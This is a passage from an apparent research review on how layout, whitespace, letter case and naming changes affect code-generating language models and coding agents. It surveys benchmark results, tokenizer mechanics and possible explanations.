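| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | naming | 6.61 | 10.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | spacing | 7.24 | 11.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | spacing | 5.09 | 7.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | spacing | 5.80 | 7.12 |

Results flipped more often in all six comparisons when the pieces changed. However, the two groups contain different programs. A long program with many names is more likely to include one that splits differently, and it may also be harder to translate or repair, so difficulty could explain part of the gap.

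Results also flipped fairly often when the pieces stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, these cases account for 474 of the 731 flips under the spacing rules, so broken-up names can explain only some of the flips.

### Larger models and the Qwen exception

The largest model in each family was the least sensitive to spaces, and its advantage over the smaller models was statistically significant (Wilcoxon test). But average sensitivity rose from the small to the medium model in all three families. For Qwen, it rose from 7.07 to 8.87 per cent.

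For name changes, model size made no significant difference, and Qwen's sensitivity rose slightly with size, from 7.73 to 7.95 to 8.27 per cent. This apparent exception to the idea that larger models are more robust depends on how the score treats gains. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved about 37 per cent of the original inputs and the 32B model about 73 per cent. If those rates also hold for the inputs that the naming rules altered, the 1.5B model lost 80 of roughly 830 correct answers, or nearly 10 per cent, and the 32B model lost 83 of roughly 1,640, or 5 per cent. On the same assumption, the 7B model lost about 6 per cent.

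By this measure, the larger Qwen models still solved more of the problems they could already solve. Their sensitivity is higher because they also gained more correct answers, probably on problems they had only just failed. A weak model looks steady because it fails many problems however the names are written.

### Capitals and stray spaces in the description

The older results from Wang and colleagues, for prompts without partial code, include much larger drops. These are the Robust Drops, in per cent:

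| Edit | Versions per problem | CodeGen-16B-mono, HumanEval | Average of nine models, HumanEval | CodeGen-16B-mono, MBPP | Average of nine models, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitals in the description | 5 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 34.6 | 50.0 |
| Spaces added to or removed from the description | 5 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 29.3 | 44.4 |
| Random capitals in the function name | 5 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
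| Function name switched between snake_case and camelCase | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 HumanEval problems from the original prompts. When the descriptions contained random capitals, it solved 29 problems in all five altered versions, a drop of 42 per cent. Stray spaces caused the same drop. Of the ten edits to descriptions, these two harmed this model most, followed by mistyped letters (a 38 per cent drop) and swapped letters (32 per cent). However, the capitals changed far more characters than the typing errors did.

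After the switch to camelCase, the same model failed four problems it had solved before and solved two it had failed, a net loss of two. On MBPP it lost 34 problems and gained 35. A model from 2022 thus showed the pattern that Li and colleagues found in newer ones, in which the total number of solved problems stays about the same even though many individual results change.

One of those losses is a task from MBPP, to remove the lower-case letters from a string. CodeGen-16B-mono solved it under the original name and failed under the camelCase one (descriptions left out here):

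```python
def remove_lowercase(str1):
    return "".join([i for i in str1 if i.isupper()])

def removeLowercase(str1):
    str2 = str1.lower()
    return str2
```

For `"PYTHon"`, the first version returns `"PYTH"` and the second returns `"python"`, nearly the opposite of what the description asks for. The second version also contradicts all three examples of correct output in the prompt.

### Why noise and naming conventions are different tests

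The 42 per cent figure for random capitals is a worst case over five versions, while the 4 per cent figure for the switch of naming style comes from only one, so the two are not comparable measurements of how much letter case matters. Liu and colleagues found much smaller drops when they used a single version of the random blank lines, and the figures for random capitals might shrink in a similar way.

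Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because random capitals in the function name also have five versions and the same probability of 0.35, yet they lower CodeGen-16B-mono's performance by 16 per cent. A model can do without a readable function name more easily than without a readable description, because the description is the main statement of the task in these prompts and the name mostly repeats a few words of it.

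The edits also test different abilities. `removeLowercase` follows a real naming convention and contains the same words as before, so a model that fails because of it depends on a particular naming style. A description such as "Return the s um of thefactorials" is damaged text, which the model has to repair before it can start on the problem. Failing to do so is also a weakness, since people do make typing errors, but it is a weakness in reading English. For a programmer who wants to know whether an assistant can cope with the naming style of an existing project, the relevant result is in the last row of the table.

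### Changing the words, and case in newer models

Changing the words in a name does far more damage than changing their case. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested code completion with names that were anonymous, and so gave no clue to their purpose, or confusing, and so gave a false one:

| Model | Original names (%) | Anonymous names (%) | Confusing names (%) |
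|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Confusing names lowered Llama 3 70B's score by 21 points. In the tests by Li and colleagues, changing letter case never lowered the score of a Llama 3 model of the same size by more than three points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the large gap suggests that models rely much more on the words in a name than on its capitalization. The anonymous names did surprisingly little harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved with them.

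*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), the most recent study of letter case in ordinary prompts, examines how capitals shift a model's attention. Alternating capitals lowered accuracy in every tested model that answers without reasoning first, by up to 13.96 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Other patterns of capitals raised average accuracy by as much as 8.95 points, and the paper suggests that models have learned to treat capitals as a sign of importance. If so, random capitals in a task description put emphasis in arbitrary places.

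Models that reason before answering were affected less, with accuracy typically changing by less than half a point. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested only models that answer directly. If reasoning models are also this stable on programming tasks, much of the sensitivity to case in those two studies may already be out of date.

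## Do current models and coding agents still need the layout?

Adding a blank line or a stray space leaves the rest of a file tidy. Pan and colleagues tested whether models need tidy files at all by removing all the layout that the grammar doesn't require.

The problems come from McEval, which programmers wrote separately for each language instead of translating from Python. It has 314 problems in C++, 318 in C#, 355 in Java and 330 in Python. Ten models filled the gap in each program once with the layout and once without, at a temperature of 0.

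### Accuracy with and without layout

These are the pass@1 scores in per cent, first with the layout and then without it:

| Model | C++ | C# | Java | Python (spaces only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.1 → 76.8 | 87.7 → 86.8 | 70.7 → 71.3 | 81.8 → 85.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 90.3 → 87.7 | 68.5 → 69.0 | 84.5 → 87.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.5 → 67.2 | 77.4 → 76.4 | 67.9 → 67.9 | 71.2 → 71.8 |
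| Magicoder 6.7B | 65.9 → 64.3 | 73.6 → 73.6 | 63.7 → 63.7 | 44.2 → 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 → 61.8 | 76.7 → 77.7 | 63.1 → 65.6 | 66.4 → 71.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.4 → 62.4 | 78.3 → 77.7 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 52.1 → 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.0 → 46.8 | 51.6 → 48.7 | 56.1 → 58.9 | 50.9 → 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.2 → 46.8 | 45.6 → 49.1 | 47.9 → 51.3 | 66.7 → 63.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.5 → 38.2 | 47.8 → 50.6 | 36.9 → 43.4 | 73.6 → 70.3 |
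| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 16.9 → 12.7 | 15.4 → 15.7 | 15.8 → 17.7 | 20.9 → 20.3 |

Without the layout, 20 of the 40 scores rose, 15 fell and 5 stayed the same. The average rose by 0.7 points. Only four changes were statistically significant, all improvements: GPT-3.5 in C++ and Java, Qwen2.5 in C++, and GPT-4o in Python. Pan and colleagues suggest that the stripped code may contain fewer distractions. But three of the four gains came from models that had solved less than 40 per cent of the problems, and the scores of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed in C++ and Java.

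The smaller models' scores changed more, with some rising and others falling. In C++, Phi-3.5 solved a quarter fewer problems, from an already low count, while Qwen2.5 went from 123 solved problems to 147.

The Python scores show that the stronger models can do without the spaces around operators and after commas. Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5 each lost about three points without those spaces, but neither loss was significant. The Python code kept its indentation, so the scores don't show whether models need it.

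### What each element costs in tokens

Stripping the layout removed 34.9 per cent of the code tokens in Java, 31.1 per cent in C++, 25.3 per cent in C# and 6.5 per cent in Python. For three of the models, Pan and colleagues also removed one element at a time. The table gives averages over C++, C# and Java, in per cent:

| Removed | Claude 3.7, tokens saved | Claude 3.7, solved | Gemini 1.5, tokens saved | Gemini 1.5, solved | GPT-4o, tokens saved | GPT-4o, solved |
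|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 77.2 | 0 | 71.3 | 0 | 67.8 |
| Spaces | 3.9 | 76.3 | 4.4 | 66.5 | 10.7 | 68.8 |
| Indents | 7.9 | 76.4 | 8.9 | 67.6 | 9.6 | 68.5 |
| Line breaks | 14.6 | 77.5 | 17.5 | 67.9 | 7.5 | 69.0 |
| All three | 29.1 | 76.5 | 35.2 | 70.5 | 31.3 | 68.3 |

Line breaks use the most tokens for Claude and Gemini, and spaces use the most for GPT-4o, because each company has its own tokenizer. Removing all the formatting at once saves more tokens than the three separate savings added together, probably because a tokenizer often encodes a line break and the indent after it as one token, which disappears only when both are gone.

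The share of problems Gemini 1.5 solved fell by 3.4 to 4.7 points when one of the three layout elements was removed, but by only 0.8 points when all three were.

### Writing without layout is harder than reading it

The models rarely copied the stripped style. On average, the code they wrote was only 2.5 per cent shorter than the same code in the standard format. Pan and colleagues then asked two of the models to omit the layout from their answers, with either a short or a longer instruction.

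With the longer instruction, Gemini 1.5's C++ score fell from 67.2 to 11.1 per cent. The model tended to delete spaces that the grammar requires, turning `static bool` into `staticbool`. GPT-4o followed the same instruction successfully in C++, C# and Java, but in Python, where indents and line breaks are part of the grammar, its score fell from 71.5 to 59.7 per cent.

The short instruction was "Output code without formatting, maintaining syntax." GPT-4o still produced largely ordinary formatted code, but its scores rose by 7.9 points in C++, 8.1 in C#, 2.9 in Java and 9.4 in Python. Adding this one sentence to the prompt changed the model's accuracy more than removing the whole layout did.

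### Why earlier tests found larger drops

These results seem to conflict with the older ones, in which CodeGen-16B-mono failed a sixth of the problems it had solved once random blank lines were added. The difference comes partly from the models, which are mostly newer, and partly from the scoring. Pan and colleagues used one edited version of each prompt, whereas the older figure counts the worst result from five versions.

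The edits also differ, since fully stripped code is consistent and resembles the minified code on the web, while a stray backslash matches no common style. Gemini's trouble with half-stripped files fits this explanation, and Pan and colleagues suspect such files are rare in training data. But Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o handled them, so irregular layout doesn't impair every model.

A steady average can also hide changes on individual problems, as it did when Li and colleagues changed the case of names. Pan and colleagues don't report how many problems changed outcome, but their significance tests provide some evidence. In C++, Phi-3.5 solved 53 problems with the layout and 40 without it. If those 13 losses had been the only changes, McNemar's test would give p = 0.0002. Pan and colleagues report that none of the drops was significant, so Phi-3.5 must also have solved some problems without the layout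 that it had failed with it. Claude 3.7 solved 229 C++ problems both with and without the layout, but they may not have been the same problems.

### An agent that reads whole files

A coding agent is a language model with added software that lets it work on a repository (all the files of a project). Most agents can search the files, edit them and run commands. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from twelve open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent has to change the code so that certain failing tests pass, without breaking tests that already pass.

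Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, come closest to testing an agent with layout edits alone. Their agent is a simple one without tools. The model ranks the files by their paths, receives up to 100,000 tokens of source code in one prompt, and writes a patch made up of passages to find and passages to put in their place. GPT-4.1 attempted 100 of the tasks under each of these conditions:

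| Change to the source code | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Blank lines removed | 41 |
| Spaces around operators removed | 41 |
| Indentation reduced | 36 |
| Comments removed | 45 |
| Docstrings removed | 43 |

A difference of five tasks is too small to mean much. Even if the model had lost five tasks and gained none, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06. The temperature was 0.8, so two runs on identical files would also differ. Hrubec and Cito warn against relying on small differences.

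The fall of ten tasks with reduced indentation is more likely to be real, because the researchers found a cause for several of the failures. They had narrowed the indents, for instance from four spaces to two, but told the model to write its patch with four-space indents, which it didn't always do. In one task from the Django project, the patch applied to the file, but its lines had lost their nesting and Python raised an IndentationError. This resembles the TabError problem. The narrower indents reduced input tokens by only 3 per cent.

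On the full benchmark, the share of tasks GPT-5 mini solved fell from 50 to 38 per cent. That run also removed comments and shortened names, so it doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

### Edit tools that need exact spacing

Many agents edit a file by quoting the old passage and supplying a new one. If the tool requires an exact match, a single wrong space in the quotation makes the edit fail. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the descriptions of an agent's tools using the agent's past runs. For the edit tool of OpenCode, an open-source agent, the method produced an instruction to copy the exact bytes of the file, "including whitespace, indentation, and line endings".

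Other software tolerates such mistakes. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has nine ways of finding the quoted passage. It tries an exact match first, and later steps treat any run of whitespace as one space or ignore indentation and blank lines. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives agents actions that work on the structure of the code. Using them lowered the cost of running GPT-5 by 19.5 per cent and raised its pass rate, although it is unclear how much of the gain comes from avoiding spacing errors.

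Text search has a similar weakness. An agent that searches a repository for `math.factorial` won't find `math. factorial`. A second search may well find it, so the edit might slow the agent down without making it fail the task.

### Checking the answer and trying again

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that translates single C files into Rust. The system compiles each translation, compares its behaviour with the original's on many generated inputs, and sends any errors back to the model, which gets up to five attempts.

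The paper applies 51 kinds of edit to 50 files, using GPT-4o mini. The few edits that concern layout or case either change the indentation with a standard code formatter or change the naming convention. The paper gives no separate figures for either kind. It reports results by broad category, and most are close to the result for unedited code. The clear exception is a structural edit that moves blocks of code into new functions.

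Letting the model correct its mistakes changed the results more than most of the edits did. On unedited files, the probability that at least one of five runs gave a correct translation was 69 per cent when the model had one attempt per run and 78 per cent when it had two. On average, edited files scored one percentage point lower than unedited ones with a single attempt, and practically the same with up to five. An agent that can run its own code would probably also notice and fix an IndentationError, which the agent built by Hrubec and Cito could not do.

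### Structural edits and the choice of agent software

Tests on the newer agents mostly change the structure of the code. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 14 kinds of edit, such as swapping `if` and `else` branches, renaming local variables and inserting dead code. None is a whitespace, line-break or letter-case edit.

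The experiment tested four models, Qwen 3.6-27B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs, OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE agent. The 54 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, to separate the effect of the edits from ordinary variation between runs. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, by at most 6.7 points, and six of the falls were significant.

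Which model was most robust depended on the coding agent it ran in. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, and 5.2 points in OpenCode, the most. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent, the largest loss in the study. In OpenCode, it lost the least of the four models on the same tasks. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7 points, so a different selection of tasks might also have changed the ranking.

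The software could matter even more directly with layout edits, since a strict edit tool rejects a misquoted space and a tolerant one accepts it. This is a guess, because the experiment included no layout edits.

Some agents noticed that someone had tampered with the code. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 looked at the project's history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before fixing the bug. An agent could undo a layout edit in the same way, and the experimenter would then measure its response to the original file.

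Two other studies of agents use terms that suggest layout but test something else. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a "layout reordering" that changes the order of functions and classes within a file. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4 Flash by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Replacing the project's own names lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, but the new names kept the old capitalization style, so this doesn't test letter case.

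*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of six repositories, which differed in features such as duplicated code and overlong functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the same pass rate on both but used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens on the cleaner versions. If untidy layout also increases token use, pass rates alone won't show it.

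### The strongest models of 2026

A search found no test of the strongest 2026 models on layout edits alone, though one may exist. The newest models with separate results for layout are DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1, released between December 2024 and April 2025. Pan and colleagues presented their study at a software engineering conference in April 2026, when the newest model in it was more than a year old.

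Newer models may well be less sensitive to layout, since blank lines affected Llama 3 and Magicoder less than the models of 2022. But Mahmud and colleagues found that their edits can reduce a more capable model's performance more than a weaker one's in the same agent software, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Some of these edits add decoys, such as unused text containing a word from the bug report, which can lead an agent to search in the wrong place. Blank lines can't do that, so the result is only weak evidence of how the same model would handle untidy layout.

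## Why does layout change what a model writes?

Researchers have proposed several causes. An edit may break familiar names into unfamiliar subword tokens, produce text that was rare in the training data, or differ from the formatting the model usually produces. The model may also be making reasonable use of layout as a clue to what comes next. Several of these causes can act at once, and the published experiments only partly separate them.

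### How one space changes the tokens

Adding a space after the dot in `math.factorial(n)` changes how most current tokenizers split the name, because they work in two stages. A fixed pattern first cuts the text into rough chunks, a step called pre-tokenization. Byte-pair encoding then builds subword tokens within each chunk, so no token spans two chunks.

1. In Llama 3's pattern, and in others like it, a run of letters takes one preceding character with it, such as a dot, a bracket, a space or a tab. So `.factorial` is a single chunk.
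2. The tokenizer in this example has a token for `.factor` but none for `.factorial`, so the chunk becomes `.factor` and `ial`.
3. After the edit, the letters take the space with them instead of the dot. The chunks are now `.` and ` factorial`.
4. The tokenizer does have a token for ` factorial`, so the name is now in one piece.
5. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. It learned these lists separately, so it has to work out from the surrounding tokens that `ial` is the end of "factorial".

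Adding a space can also split a group of symbols into separate tokens. In one example from Li and colleagues, both brackets and the colon in `main():` form a single token with the line break after them. A space before the colon splits that token into two.

Changing the indent from spaces to a tab also changes the token for the keyword that follows. With a four-space indent, Llama 3's pattern groups the first three spaces into one chunk and the fourth space with `return` into another. With a tab, the tab and `return` form one chunk.

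### Do names in new pieces explain the failures?

In the largest models, results flipped more often when an edit changed how a name was split into tokens. In their full results, Li and colleagues report the same gap for all nine models, under both the naming and the spacing rules.

Their appendix also separates names whose pieces joined up from names that split further. Pooling the nine models gives these sensitivities, in per cent:

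| What happened to the pieces | Naming rules | Spacing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Only joined | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Only split | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Some joined, some split | 9.0 | 13.7 |

Under the naming rules, joining pieces made little difference, while splitting them was associated with more flips. This fits the idea that a model has more trouble recognising a broken-up name. The spacing rules don't show the same contrast. In both cases, differences in program difficulty could still account for part of the gap.

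Even if the gap is taken at face value, names split into new pieces would account for only about one flip in eight. If every input had flipped at the rate of those whose names stayed the same, the naming rules would have caused about 1,620 flips instead of 1,867, and the spacing rules about 8,410 instead of 9,563.

Tokenization as a whole could still matter more than that. When Li and colleagues sort the inputs, they ignore new token boundaries exactly where they insert a space, so a program in which `():` breaks in two can count as "unchanged". Their comparison has no group in which all the tokens stayed the same.

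### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers for every token into a new list, called a hidden state. Li and colleagues compared these states before and after each edit in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, using the last token of each altered stretch. In the factorial example, that means comparing `ial` with ` factorial`. Their measure was cosine similarity:

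cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was almost 0 at the input layer, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the last one.

Li and colleagues conclude that the problem originates in the early embeddings. But one would expect any two different tokens to start with low similarity, including tokens that cause no trouble. The rise in similarity suggests that the model largely recovers the shared meaning, so the harm must come from the remaining difference.

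The similarity stayed low even in the middle layers for two spacing rules, one that puts a space inside `()` and another that puts a space between `)` and `.`. According to the paper, these match the rules with the highest sensitivity. That is true of the first, but the second changed average accuracy by only 0.16 points and isn't among the most disruptive rules the paper lists.

The analysis lacks a baseline from pairs of different names, which it needs because middle-layer states can be fairly similar even for unrelated text. It also doesn't test whether similarity was lower on the inputs whose results flipped.

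A further analysis subtracted the model's internal state before each edit from its state afterward and plotted the differences in two dimensions. Naming and spacing edits formed separate groups, and so did the individual rules within each kind. The middle layers therefore still carry some information about which naming or spacing edit someone made.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Ordinary models differ in so many ways that it is hard to blame the tokenizer for any one difference. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data source and starting values, changing only the tokenizer. The tokenizers treat whitespace in different ways:

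| Treatment | Examples | What happens to an eight-space indent |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | mBERT, XGLM | It shrinks to one space |
| Individual | GPT-2 | Each space counts separately |
| Manual | Phi-3, Gemma-2 | Ready-made tokens cover runs of spaces |
| Learned | Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, GPT-4o | Tokens cover the runs that were frequent in training text |
| Bytes | ByT5 | Each space is one byte |

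A tokenizer that normalizes whitespace would keep the tab edit and added blank lines from affecting a model, because the difference would never reach it. It would also hide the nesting of Python code from the model, including which lines belong to a loop.

Altıntaş and colleagues left out coding tasks because models of this size performed inconsistently on them. Their evidence comes from short multiple-choice questions. These are the relative drops in accuracy on restyled English text, in per cent:

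| Tokenizer | Lower case | Capitalized | Spaced out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 1 | −3 | 66 |
| ByT5 | 6 | 6 | 69 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 21 | 63 |
| Qwen 3 | 9 | 11 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 5 | 68 |
| XGLM | 11 | 32 | 61 |
| Average of all fourteen | 7 | 14 | 64 |

The choice of tokenizer made a real difference to how well models handled capitals. TokenMonster, which did best, gives a word much the same tokens whether or not it is capitalized or follows a space. Many other tokenizers store "hello" and "Hello" as unrelated tokens.

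Spaced-out text badly hurt every model's performance. ByT5 reads single bytes, so an extra space adds a unit to its input but can't split an existing one. It still lost 69 per cent, slightly more than average, so broken subword tokens can't explain its loss. The comparison isn't perfect, because ByT5 was trained on less than half as much text as any of the other models. Spaced-out English is also altered far more than code with a space after a dot.

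In one example from the paper, fourteen models answered a question about cubic metres, with the unit written in several ways. All fourteen answered correctly when the unit was plain `m^3`, eight when it was in dollar signs, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and two when it also had braces around the 3. Adding spaces inside the braces left the number at two. Altıntaş and colleagues blame "trivial whitespace differences", but the number of correct answers fell only when symbols were added.

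### The same text in different tokens

In the experiments on code, the characters and the tokens changed together. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed only the tokens. This is possible because the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. For example, a model normally receives ` cat` as one token, but an experimenter can feed it ` c` and `at`.

They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, once with randomly chosen finer splits and once with every character as its own token. The table gives the share of the normal score that each model kept, in per cent:

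| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The first two models did surprisingly well, given that none of the models had been trained on such splits. The two sets of results are compatible, even though this one looks like evidence against tokenization as the cause of layout failures. Random splitting breaks up words throughout the prompt, and it lowered Qwen's score by 6.6 per cent. A spacing rule usually affects far fewer names, so its net effect should be smaller, which is mostly what Li and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues report only average scores, which can hide many individual flips. In both studies, Llama models were more affected than Qwen models.

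On one code task, the unusual tokens even helped. Llama 3.1 8B picked the correct description of a program from four options 68.6 per cent of the time with normal tokens and 82.9 per cent with single-character tokens. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling. However, choosing a description is easier than writing a program, so the result might not apply to code generation.

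Base models, which have learned only to continue text, did much worse. When asked for a recipe, one began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could usually recognise oddly split words, repeating them correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, but it couldn't tell an odd split from a real misspelling (48.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50). The instruction-tuned version was hardly better at telling them apart (55.8 per cent), yet it answered fluently.

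Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the format of the conversation. A base model continues the prompt in the same apparent style, including its mistakes, whereas an instruction-tuned model treats the prompt as someone else's message and starts its own reply. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model without the markers that separate the prompt from the reply, the share of common English words in its output fell from 79 to 7 per cent.

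Many of the layout tests from 2022 asked base models to continue a half-written file, which offers no such separation. Those models may have treated an oddly formatted file as careless work and continued it in the same style. This could partly explain why blank lines affected Llama-3-8B-Instruct so much less. It can't be the full explanation, because the nine models that reacted to added spaces were all instruction-tuned.

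### Are rare patterns the harmful ones?

A model has less practice with patterns that seldom appear in its training data. Li and colleagues estimated how rare their patterns are by searching GitHub, a major source of training code. In Java, they found 144 million matches for `()` and 195,000 for `( )`, a ratio of 0.14 per cent. GitHub's search allowed them to count only some of the patterns. Here are the ratios next to the average change in accuracy:

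| Rule | Space goes between | Language | Spaced form as share of normal form (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | `)` and `.` | Java | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| S14 | `(` and `)` | Java | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| S11 | `)` and `;` | Java | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| S8 | `++` and `)` | Java | 2.90 | +0.16 |
| S13 | `)` and `)` | Java | 3.33 | −0.30 |
| S16 | `(` and name | Java | 3.84 | −0.36 |
| S15 | `.` and name | Java | 16.22 | −1.15 |
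| S9 | `.` and `*` | Java | 21.35 | −0.37 |
| S14 | `(` and `)` | Python | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| S7 | `[` and name | Python | 1.83 | −0.22 |
| S10 | `)` and `:` | Python | 1.84 | −0.02 |
| S16 | `(` and name | Python | 2.76 | −0.40 |
| S4 | `]` and `)` | Python | 3.81 | −0.24 |
| S13 | `)` and `)` | Python | 4.07 | −0.16 |
| S15 | `.` and name | Python | 37.94 | −0.62 |

Rarity generally predicts harm poorly, although Li and colleagues point out that every ratio is below 100 per cent and that S14 is both rare and disruptive. In Java, the rarest pattern, S3, had almost no effect, and one of the most common, S15, had the largest. If rarer patterns did more harm, the rank correlation between the last two columns would be clearly positive, but it is −0.45 for Java and 0.07 for Python.

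The counts may be part of the problem. A dot followed by a space and a word is rare in code but occurs between any two sentences of a comment, so the figures for S15 are probably much too high. S9 has a similar problem, since many Java comments end with a full stop, a space and `*/`. Without these two rules, the correlation for Java is about −0.09, which still doesn't support the idea.

The last column is also an imperfect measure of harm because it depends on how many programs contain the pattern and how often it appears in them, and because gains cancel losses. A better test would compare rarity with sensitivity to each rule, but the paper shows those values only in charts.

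### The models' own formatting habits

Models are more likely to produce some layouts than others, which might make the less likely ones harder for them to handle. In *Compressed Code*, Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2026) measured how likely five models were to produce various whitespace tokens without a prompt. Spaces were more likely than a tab in every model. The difference was largest in a Llama-based model, where four spaces were about 60 times as likely as a tab.

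The paper says that larger models particularly favour four spaces, in line with Python's style guide. Its figures are less clear, since two spaces were more likely than four in three of the five models, including the largest. All these probabilities were at most about one in 4,600. They were also measured at the start of an empty document, which is an odd place to look for indentation. It would be better to measure them after a line such as `for n in numbers:`.

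Models also seem to use fewer blank lines than people do. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares correct Python functions from GPT-4 and four smaller models with the human-written originals. On average, about a quarter of each model's functions differed from the originals in blank lines, and the models tended to leave out blank lines between blocks of code. *MultiAIGCD* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting machine-written code, shows one problem with a human solution and several model solutions. Only the human solution has two or more blank lines in a row.

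Models' formatting habits are regular enough to help detect the code they write. The detectors in *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) use features such as the share of blank lines and the mix of snake_case and camelCase. The paper describes model-written code as more uniform than human code.

None of this shows that a model reads code less well when the layout differs from its own. Comparing two studies gives a rough check. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found that DeepSeek and Qwen models use more snake_case in Java than Claude and ChatGPT do. If these habits affected reading, the DeepSeek and Qwen models should cope well when someone converts Java names to snake_case. In tests by Li and colleagues, all three DeepSeek models scored slightly lower after this change, by 0.25 to 0.65 points. The smallest Qwen model gained 1.68 points, but it gained at least as much from the two other naming styles.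 This comparison shows no sign of an effect, though the evidence is weak because the two studies may have used different versions of the models.

Habits probably matter more when the model writes, since a habit of indenting with spaces can cause a TabError in a tab-indented file.

### A blank line as a clue

Programmers often use blank lines to separate blocks of code. A blank line therefore carries information about what comes next, and a model that has learned to predict text should use that information.

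Suppose that 30 per cent of statements are the last in their block. A blank line follows 40 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a block has ended, given a blank line, is

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 77 per cent

Without a blank line, the forecast is 21 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how an edit that doesn't change how the code runs can greatly change a reasonable forecast. Indentation is an even stronger clue in Python, where it marks the end of a block.

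This explanation fits the older HumanEval results, in which a blank line after the unfinished code did more harm than one after the docstring. A blank line after code can suggest that a section is finished, while one after a docstring is ordinary. But the blank line after the code also comes right before the point where the model starts writing, and anything there may have more influence.

The `sum_squares` failure fits less well, since the model kept the `if` statement open after the blank line.

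### Near ties

Some flips may have nothing to do with layout in particular. With greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable token, even if its probability is 41 per cent and the next token's is 40. Almost any change to the prompt shifts these probabilities slightly, which can change the token it picks, and one different token early on can lead to a different program.

If near ties are common, losses and gains should be about equal on problems that the model only just solves or only just fails. The changes in letter case came close to that pattern. They flipped results on 8 per cent of inputs even when every name was still split into the same tokens. Random blank lines and a space after every operator in Java caused more losses than gains, so near ties can't be the only explanation. None of these studies included a control edit, such as changing one word in an irrelevant comment, which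 would show how many flips to expect from any small change.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The explanations make different predictions about when a model should be most sensitive:

| Cause | Sensitivity should be highest when |
|---|---|
| Token splits | a name ends up in more pieces, even if the text is the same |
| Rarity | the pattern was uncommon in the training data |
| The model's habits | the model itself would seldom write the pattern |
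| Layout as a clue | the pattern usually says something about the next line |
| Near ties | the model was undecided before the edit, whatever the edit was |

An experimenter could separate the tokens from the text by combining the two methods described above. For the factorial example, there are four conditions:

| Text | Name in one piece | Name in two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| `math.factorial` | `.` + `factorial` | `.factor` + `ial` |
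| `math. factorial` | `.` + ` factorial` | `.` + ` factor` + `ial` |

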